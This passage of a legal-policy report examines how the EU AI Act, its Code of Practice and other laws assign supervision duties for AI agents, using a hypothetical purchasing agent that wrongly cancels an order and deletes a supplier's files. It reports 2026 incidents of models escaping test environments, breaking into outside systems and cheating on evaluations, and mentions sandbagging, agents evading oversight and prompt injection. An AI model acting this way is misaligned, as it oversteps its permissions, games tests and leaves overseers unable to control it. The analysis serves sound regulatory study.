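| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | No | No | Yes, if it controls them | Yes, if it controls them |
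| Follow a voluntary code (Article 95) | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Before selling the high-risk version, the software firm would have several other duties, including risk management, technical documentation and registration in an EU database. The Act does not require either company to know what the current agent is doing on a given night, though data protection and product law may add duties.

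High-risk status would not fully solve the wholesaler's problem either. Article 14 requires oversight to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as unfair treatment of a driver. A stop button would halt the whole agent, including its ordering functions. But the software firm could probably focus its other oversight measures on the choice of drivers and do little to help anyone notice a mistaken cancellation, because a lost order is a commercial loss.

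### What authorities can do

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out what national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, must do about AI systems that present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents such a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it finds a breach, it must require the company responsible to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not take adequate action, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice.

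This procedure would be of little use against the purchasing agent. The cancelled order caused a financial loss, which is not in itself a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The supplier might argue that deleting its files interfered with its right to property, or with the privacy of people named in them, but the authority would still have to find a breach of the Act before ordering anything. If the software firm had met its transparency duties and both companies had trained their staff, there might be no breach. Leaving the agent unsupervised would not be a breach. Article 82 lets authorities act against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if the system is high-risk.

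It is also unclear whether Article 79 covers ordinary agents. Its text refers to AI systems in general, but a recital reproduced by the legal documentation site Springlex describes a narrower procedure that should apply to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that present a risk and breach the transparency rules. A recital cannot override an article, but a court could use it to interpret one.

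Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority can correct a provider's classification only if the provider has classified the system as non-high-risk under Article 6(3), the exemption for systems with a limited role in a listed use. A provider that made an honest mistake still faces a fine if it does not bring the system into compliance by the authority's deadline.

The authority can find these exempt systems because their providers must register them in the EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. The purchasing agent is not in the database, because its provider claims no exemption. If the software firm added the driver-ranking feature and wrongly assumed that Annex III did not cover it, Article 80 as worded would not apply. The authority would have to use Article 79 and would first need a reason to suspect a risk. Until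 December 2027, the authority also has no high-risk duties to enforce for listed uses.

These powers are a poor substitute for a duty to supervise. On the night of the cancelled order, a supervisor with the right alerts and the power to intervene could have stopped the agent after the cancellation and before it deleted the files. An authority can act only once it hears about the problem, and nothing in the Act requires the wholesaler to report it. The supplier could file a complaint if it had grounds to think someone had broken the Act, but it might not know that an AI system was involved. The logs might no longer exist by the time an official investigated, since neither company has to keep them. Any measures the authority imposed would also concern the product and its future sale, and Article 79 does not let it restore the files or reinstate the order.

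A duty to supervise also makes companies prepare before anything goes wrong, because they have to decide who will watch the agent, what that person can see and how to stop it. The possibility of later enforcement can encourage similar preparation, but only where an authority would have a breach to punish.

### Whether Article 14 suits agents

Article 14 may work poorly even for high-risk agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes a kind of control that is difficult to achieve over an agent. It assumes that a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time, but agents can act faster than anyone can read, and one agent may direct several others. It also assumes that halting the system or reversing its actions is technically feasible. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger specified in advance, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier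 state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Gardhouse and colleagues add that close supervision is expensive and can remove the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work independently.

A related, shorter article by two of the paper's three authors, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), argues that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, and that meaningful control of agents depends more on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automatic logging. It calls for the technical standards that support the Act to explain how providers can meet Article 14 when the system is an autonomous agent.

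The best reply is that Article 14 sets a result and leaves the method open. Nannini and colleagues argue that the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle and that standards must work out the details, including how to deal with the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps by itself. The article's wording gives this view some support. It ties oversight to the level of autonomy, allows measures built into the software, accepts a "similar procedure" in place of a stop button, and does not require a person to read every step as it happens.

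On this view, an agent that nobody can stop safely has a design flaw, and Article 14 rightly keeps it off the market for high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that agents whose behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The provider can often make an agent easier to control by limiting what it does alone. The software firm could hold every cancellation for an hour before sending it, move deleted files to a recoverable folder, and require approval above 10,000 euros. The agent would then have a safe state to return to, and people would not have to watch it constantly.

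This answers much of the objection about irreversible actions, but some of the other problems are harder. Providers still lack the standards meant to explain Article 14. Nannini and colleagues also quote a report by The Future Society, the policy organisation where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, which predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, may lead an agent to evade oversight, in which case delays and logs would help less.

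The software firm also depends on the company that supplies its model. The firm can record that the agent cancelled an order, but it may be unable to explain why the model generated that step or predict how often it will do so again. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require model providers to share information detailed enough for hands-on oversight of agents.

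## What loss-of-control duties require of the model provider

The company that supplies the purchasing agent's model has much heavier duties than the software firm or the wholesaler. Its model presents systemic risk, so the company must assess whether people could lose control of the model, keep that risk at an acceptable level and report serious incidents. These duties come from the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice details how to meet them.

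### Articles 51, 53 and 55

Article 51 sets out which models present systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to present such risk, but the provider can contest this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training begins. The provider can argue that the model is still well behind the most advanced models, but not that its safeguards make it harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing a systemic risk that already exists.

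The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to a statement reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition. They warned that hundreds of models could cross the fixed threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its powers to keep the group small. If it does, more agents will run on models whose providers have no duty to consider loss of control.

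Article 53(1)(b) applies more widely, to every provider of a general-purpose model except some open-source providers. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules lists what this information covers: the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions and information about the training data. Providers must supply it without being asked and keep it up to date.

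The software firm would learn from these documents how to connect the model to its tools and which uses the model company forbids. It would probably not learn how often the model cancels a valid order, since nothing on the list requires such a test. This article gives the wholesaler no right to the documents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, agent providers and deployers.

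Article 55 contains the duties that are specific to systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities
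- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The article does not mention loss of control by name. That comes from the Code.

### The Code's definition of loss of control

A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories.

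Whatever other systemic risks a signatory finds, the Safety and Security chapter requires it to assess four:

- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

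This definition concerns the model rather than any one customer's installation. If nobody at the wholesaler knew how to stop the purchasing agent, the wholesaler would have lost control of it in the everyday sense. But the model company could still change the model or switch it off, so the incident would hardly count as loss of control under the Code. The chapter also requires signatories to resolve doubts about its list of risks by using the Act's definition of systemic risk, which makes a broad reading harder.

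### Testing a model as part of an agent

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It develops scenarios for each risk, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must update the assessment if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or companies have begun to build it into different systems. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points set in advance.

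Appendix 3.2 requires test conditions that match the model's expected use, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access", because testing a model that can only answer questions reveals little about what it would do with a mailbox. Scaffolding is the software around a model that turns it into an agent. Expected use includes any integration that the provider is planning or considering. It also includes integrations that the provider knows about from similar models, unless it can rule out that customers will use its own model in the same way.

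If the model provider knows that other firms build purchasing agents on comparable models, it should test its own model with access to a mailbox and an ordering system. It must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

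However, these tests are meant to find systemic risks. Testers might check whether a model with access to a company's systems copies itself elsewhere or disables the monitoring, but they would have no reason under the Code to count how many valid orders it cancels.

In its answer on agents, the European Commission cites several other passages of the chapter. Appendix 1.3.1 lists capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk, including operating autonomously and planning over long periods. Appendix 1.3.3 lists features of the setting in which a model runs, including the model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and the model's interactions with other AI systems.

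The entry on human oversight matters most for ordinary agents. The Act does not require anyone to supervise the purchasing agent, but when the model provider assesses its model, it has to consider how closely people supervise agents of this kind. If it found that most businesses leave them running unattended overnight, it would have to treat that as a possible source of risk. The Code gives the provider no authority over those businesses, although it could write conditions into its contracts.

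The seventh point of Measure 5.1, which covers safeguards, refers to techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. It is one of eight examples, none of them compulsory. A signatory may instead filter the model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, or limit access to vetted users at first, as long as its safeguards are appropriate and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The software firm therefore cannot insist that the model company supply it with monitoring tools.

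### Accepting risk and monitoring after release

The Code lets each signatory define its own risk tiers for each of the four listed risks and does not set a maximum level of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For loss of control, a company might define one tier as the ability to work unattended for several days and the next as the ability to switch off monitoring without anyone noticing. The signatory must explain why a model in a given tier is acceptable, with a safety margin for testing errors and failed safeguards.

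If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. This could mean withdrawing a model already on sale. This is the strongest commitment in the chapter, but it depends on thresholds that the signatory sets itself. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this kind of discretion could weaken the constraints on agents. The AI Office can challenge a threshold that looks too generous, because it receives the signatory's safety framework and its report on each model, both unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise.

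After release, the signatory must keep gathering information about what the model can do and its effects. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who find faults, watching public forums and software repositories, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. The signatory must also give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions.

A signatory must submit its first report on a serious incident within two days of learning of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It must also tell the companies that build on its model, and their users, about any direct channels for reporting incidents,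 but the Code cannot oblige these companies and users to use them.

The chapter also specifies who inside the model company is responsible for systemic risk. One group or person oversees how the risk is managed, executives manage it, another executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors their work, and an internal auditor or similar official checks that the arrangements are adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these provisions, compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers companies a checklist. The people in these posts are responsible for the model as a whole, and none of them has to watch an agent that a customer is running.

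### What the duties leave out

According to its introductory paragraphs, the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". The paragraphs describe cooperation with downstream companies as important, but it is the model provider that commits to it. The software firm and the wholesaler have signed nothing, and Article 55 does not apply to them.

The duties also cover only systemic risks, and one wholesaler's lost order is far too small to be one. The case for applying them would be stronger if a fault in the model made thousands of purchasing agents cancel orders in the same week, because that could threaten supply across the market. The fault would still have to show up in the model company's monitoring, and each business might see only its own mistake.

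Incident reporting could cover somewhat smaller cases, because reportable incidents include serious harm to property. A cancelled order is a financial loss and probably does not qualify. The supplier's deleted files are more likely to qualify, particularly if they were valuable and nobody could restore them. But the model company could report the incident only if it learned that its model was involved, and neither the wholesaler nor the software firm has to tell it.

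A company does not become a model provider just by building an agent on another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

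Suppose the purchasing agent's model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The line would be a third of that, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the software firm fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on old purchase orders, it might use 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and the line would be about 17,000 times higher. If the firm did not know how much computing power the original training took and could not estimate it, the line would be a third of the Act's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, which is still more than 3,000 times what the firm used.

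Connecting the model to a mailbox, an order book and a shared folder involves no training, so it adds nothing to the total. Yet these connections let the agent cancel the order and delete the files. The guideline is therefore a poor measure of how much a builder has changed what a model can do in practice. Access to tools is also a recognised source of systemic risk under the Code.

The guideline makes more sense for deciding who should test and document a model. The software firm may have a few dozen employees and no access to the model's inner workings, so it could not evaluate the model for loss of control. The original provider can, and Appendix 3.2 requires it to anticipate the tools that builders will add. The Commission argues that only a very large modification changes systemic risk in ways the original provider cannot reasonably foresee. It admits that few modifications currently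 meet its threshold and that it may change its approach. The rule sensibly spares the software firm from evaluating a frontier model, but it does not give the firm the lighter duty of supervising the agent.

One exception does not depend on computing power. If a model's developer clearly excludes the EU market but a builder still puts an agent based on the model on sale there, the Commission considers the builder the model's provider. The builder then has all the duties that go with the model, even if it only added tools.

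### Three ways of supplying an agent

How much the model company can learn about an agent depends largely on who built the agent and where the model runs. The table compares three common arrangements for a model with systemic risk.

| Arrangement | What the model company can usually see | What it can do after release | Monitoring the Code requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| It also makes the agent | The model's output and the agent's actions | Change or stop either | The model as part of the agent |
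| A separate firm builds the agent and uses the model online | The text and tool requests that pass through the model | Filter requests, change the model or cut off access | The model, by appropriate methods |
| Someone runs a downloaded copy of the model | Nothing directly | Publish warnings and improved versions | The model, through outside information |

The Code requires the most of a company that makes both the model and the AI system built on it. The company's monitoring must include how the model behaves in its own AI systems, so a frontier company that sold a purchasing agent would have to collect information from agents in use. But it would be looking for signs of systemic risk, so it could notice its agents evading restrictions across many customers and still never check whether the wholesaler wanted a particular order cancelled.

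When a separate software firm builds the agent, the model company may process every request the agent makes and still understand little about it. It might see the text of a cancellation email and the request to send it, but it would not know whether the order was valid, whether somebody had approved the cancellation, or whether the software firm's program had blocked the email. The software firm knows more about this context but less about the model. The model company has power in an emergency because it can block a customer that breaks its rules, but the Code doesn't require it to follow each customer's agents closely enough to know when to intervene.

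The model company loses even this limited view once someone runs a downloaded copy. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model from its weights, the numbers that training produces, and can attempt to remove its safeguards by training it further. A provider of a model with systemic risk has no exemption for releasing it as open source. It must choose safeguards that suit its release strategy and test how well they resist removal. After release, it can watch public forums and ask for incident reports, but it cannot recall other people's copies. Nearly all the protection therefore depends on the decision whether to release the weights.

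If the downloadable model falls below the systemic-risk class, nobody in the supply chain has a loss-of-control duty. Its provider may also be exempt from supplying documentation to builders if the licence is free and open and the provider publishes the required information. An agent running on such a model could have the same access to the wholesaler's order book.

### The 2026 laboratory incidents

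The first test of these duties concerns models that escaped from their own developers' evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had used guessed logins and details it found on the internet to get into three real companies' systems during a test of its cybersecurity skills.

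OpenAI's models had also left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the incident report the Act required. The omission shows a weakness in the system, because the AI Office relies on companies to report their own incidents, and outsiders may find little evidence of what happens inside a laboratory.

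The Commission responded to the incidents with requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests to providers of advanced models covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and a decision to open formal proceedings could slip to January.

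It isn't settled whether the duties apply to a model during testing. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out unreleased models that are still in development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

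The Commission holds that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run, the main stage of its training, until the model is retired. Article 55, as reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, gives this some support because it covers risks that may stem from "the development" of these models as well as from their sale and use. The Commission's guidelines count all the versions a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. On that view, when a company tests a new version of a model it already sells, the testing is part of the lifecycle of a product on the market. The guidelines also treat a model as being on the market if its provider uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others.

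The Commission therefore has a good case when the escaped model shares its pre-training with one that customers already use. Its case is weaker for an entirely new model that has never been released, because the exclusion in the definition seems to apply directly. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so only a judgment could settle the matter.

Enforcement may be difficult even if the Commission is right about the law. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can reply that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Pandit suggested that regulators could restrict a model's access to the internet until its provider deals with the safety problems. The AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had supported a call for 100 people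 in the Office's AI safety unit.

The Commission's decision about the laboratories will settle little about agents that other companies run. In each incident, one company had developed the model, arranged the test and operated the agent, so it was clear who should have been watching. The research exemption would not be at issue for the purchasing agent, because its model is already on sale. A break-in at another company's servers can be a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, while a mistaken cancellation is not. A ruling against OpenAI could force it to contain its tests better, but the wholesaler would still be free to leave its agent unattended.

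The incidents are also weak evidence of how often ordinary agents misbehave. Google and Anthropic were testing their models' cybersecurity skills, so breaking into computers was part of the exercise, and the failure was that the models attacked real targets. An agent that buys packaging has a different task and different tools. The incidents are more relevant as a warning about technical limits. If leading AI companies can misjudge what a model can reach, a wholesaler should not assume that its own access settings will hold.

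### California and New York

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also place their duties on the developers of frontier models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Frontier developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours.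 Neither law requires a business to supervise an agent it runs on one of these models.

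## Other laws that bind those who build or run an agent

Several other laws apply to agents like the purchasing agent, and none is limited to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Some require precautions, while others determine who pays if something goes wrong.

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Those who decide how to use personal data, and companies that process it for them | Processing personal data | Mainly beforehand, with compensation afterwards |
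| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of connected products, including software | Selling the product in the EU | Beforehand and during the support period |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Makers and sellers of consumer products | Selling a product that consumers are likely to use | Beforehand, with recalls afterwards |
| Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers, including software makers | A defect that harms a person, or private property or data | Afterwards |
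| Contract law | The parties to the contract | A broken promise | Afterwards, unless the contract itself requires supervision |
| Negligence law | Anyone who owes others a duty of care | Carelessness that causes harm | Afterwards |

### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an agent processes personal data. Almost every office agent does, since even the names and work email addresses of suppliers' employees count. Most of the duties fall on the *controller*, which decides why and how to process the data. The wholesaler is the controller for the purchasing agent. If the software firm hosts the agent, the firm is normally a *processor*, which handles data on the controller's instructions and has some duties of its own.

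Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published a guide for controllers and processors, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the authority regards an agent as a way of processing data rather than as a separate technology. Adding one usually changes the processing enough to require a new compliance review. One reason, according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, is that each call to an outside service is in effect a partial export of data, which even the controller may not see. The wholesaler therefore can't rely on a review done when its buyers still wrote their own emails.

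Article 32 requires controllers and processors to keep personal data secure, with measures that suit the risk. Where appropriate, these include regular testing and the ability to restore data after an incident. For an agent, the most useful measure may be restricting its access rights. Nannini and colleagues identify minimising these rights outside the generative model as a particular challenge with agents. An agent whose account lacks permission to delete files cannot delete them, even if the model ignores an instruction not to.

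If the supplier's deleted files contained personal data, the deletion could be a personal data breach under the GDPR, which includes accidental destruction caused by a security failure. A controller must normally report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The supplier is the controller of its own files, so it might have to report a breach that the wholesaler's agent caused. The GDPR would not apply to files that held only price lists and drawings.

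Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Nannini and colleagues list this article for recruitment agents. It could also apply to the purchasing agent if the supplier were a sole trader, because cancelling someone's contract has a legal effect on them, but a supplier that is a company would have no rights under it. Even a sole trader would get human intervention only on request and after the cancellation.

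The GDPR comes closest of these laws to requiring supervision. The controller must keep its processing under control and be able to prove it, and a security failure can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the GDPR protects individuals and their data, so the wholesaler could comply fully by restricting access and keeping backups, without anyone checking whether the agent was cancelling the right orders.

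### Cybersecurity and product safety

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It covers an agent that customers install, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to work. It generally doesn't cover an agent that customers use only through a website, or one that a company builds for itself and never sells. The software firm is covered if its purchasing agent includes a program that runs on the wholesaler's computers, but probably not if the wholesaler just logs in through a browser.

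Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, and give a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when most of the other duties apply, they must also design products to be secure by default, protect them against unauthorised access, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Products must also be able to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to it, although users can opt out. An installed purchasing agent might have to record that it had deleted the supplier's files, but no one would be required to read the record.

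These duties concern security weaknesses rather than poor decisions, such as cancelling an order because the agent misread a delivery date. An attacker might hide an instruction in a supplier's email that makes the agent cancel an order. The law firm Steptoe lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the main security risks of agents, and a product that is easy to attack this way could breach the Act.

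Steptoe also points to the NIS2 Directive, which requires organisations in essential and important sectors to manage cybersecurity risks and report incidents. These sectors include food distribution, so the directive can cover a medium-sized food wholesaler, which may then need to include its AI agents in its security plans. The directive would not normally cover an office furniture wholesaler.

The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to products that consumers are intended or likely to use. A manufacturer must analyse the risks before sale, investigate complaints, correct or recall dangerous products, and report serious accidents. When assessing safety, it must consider a product's ability to learn and change. A recital of the AI Act describes this regulation as a "safety net" for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk.

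The safety net has large gaps for agents. The regulation concerns health and safety, so it could cover a household agent that switches on an oven in an empty house but not one that orders too many groceries. It defines a product as an "item" without mentioning software, so it is unclear whether it covers agents sold only as downloads. The purchasing agent falls outside the regulation because its maker sells it to businesses, and consumers are unlikely to use it.

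### Product liability

Under the revised Product Liability Directive, people harmed by defective products can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and a directive from 1985 still governs older ones. An agent already on sale can come under the new rules later if an update or its own continuous learning substantially modifies it, because it then counts as a new product.

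The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles an old argument by defining software as a product. This applies whether the customer installs the software, uses it through the cloud or pays a subscription. An AI system's provider counts as its manufacturer, so the software firm is the manufacturer of the purchasing agent. The wholesaler would be the manufacturer if it had built the agent for its own use.

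The model company can be liable as the manufacturer of a component if a defect in the model made the agent defective. An injured person could then claim full compensation from either the model company or the company that built the agent. Non-commercial developers of free and open-source software are exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

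A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after sale, and the effects of other products connected to it. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm.

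A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. A software manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It keeps control as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company. A firm that introduces a fault into an agent a year after selling it can therefore be liable for the resulting harm. This gives the firm a reason to keep checking the agent, but the directive doesn't require it to do so or to provide updates.

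A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. Member states can exclude this defence for specific types of product. Where it is available, a software firm might argue that nobody could have predicted a particular chain of an agent's actions, but the argument would be weak if researchers had already published examples of similar behaviour.

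Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes

The rules limit claims for data more than claims for other property. A freelance designer can claim for a laptop used both for work and at home if an agent's fault destroys it, but not for photographs used for both if the agent deletes them. Purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself for a claim.

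The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

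A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of damage that occurred. Failing to provide legally required logging counts as such a breach. The AI Act requires automatic logging only in high-risk systems, so a claimant could not use that rule against the maker of an ordinary agent that keeps no logs. The Cyber Resilience Act's recording requirement might fill part of this gap from December 2027.

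The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary*, it would have covered fault-based claims outside contract for damage caused by an AI system's output, or lack of output, whatever the system's risk class. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year.

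The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters to the supplier because companies could have used it, whereas they cannot use the Product Liability Directive. The supplier would still have had to prove that the wholesaler or the software firm had breached a duty of care, but the proposal would have made it easier to prove what caused the loss. It would not have required anyone to supervise the agent.

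### Contract and negligence

Contract and negligence law differ between countries, but courts generally attribute what software does to the business that uses it. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a dispute over an online flight booking that a declaration sent through a computer system comes from the person or business using the system, not from the system itself.

An early chatbot case in Canada had a similar result. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website advised Moffatt to buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline then refused the discount because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

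The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and said the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

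The case is often cited in debates about agents, but its value is limited. The chatbot only gave information, the claim was for negligent misrepresentation rather than breach of contract, and the decision does not bind other courts. Its reasoning still fits the purchasing agent well. If a company is responsible for the information its software gives customers, it is presumably also responsible for an email its software sends to cancel an order.

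A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes a chatbot that invented a university campus and promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the chatbot's provider. According to Sixth Tone, a news site, the court found that the provider had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. The wholesaler is in a weaker position than that provider, because it gave its agent a mailbox and access to the order book so that the agent could deal with suppliers.

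Since 2000, United States law has recognised contracts made by software. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) predicts that courts will draw on the rules for human representatives. Under those rules, a business is bound by an action if it authorised it, or if its own words or conduct led the other party reasonably to believe that it had. So if the wholesaler had told suppliers to treat the agent's emails as its own, it would get little help from having secretly instructed the agent never to cancel orders above 10,000 euros.

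On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit became the first US federal appeals court to rule on agents and computer-access law. Perplexity makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Amazon had tried to block the assistant and had won an injunction under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the court reasoned that the federal law applies to persons, that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool, and that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

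This supports the view that the wholesaler, as the user, is responsible for what its agent does. But the court ruled only on computer access. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that the ruling left open claims under contract law and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. The result also depended on the technical design. If the purchasing agent ran on the software firm's servers and connected from there to the supplier's folder, the firm might count as accessing the folder too.

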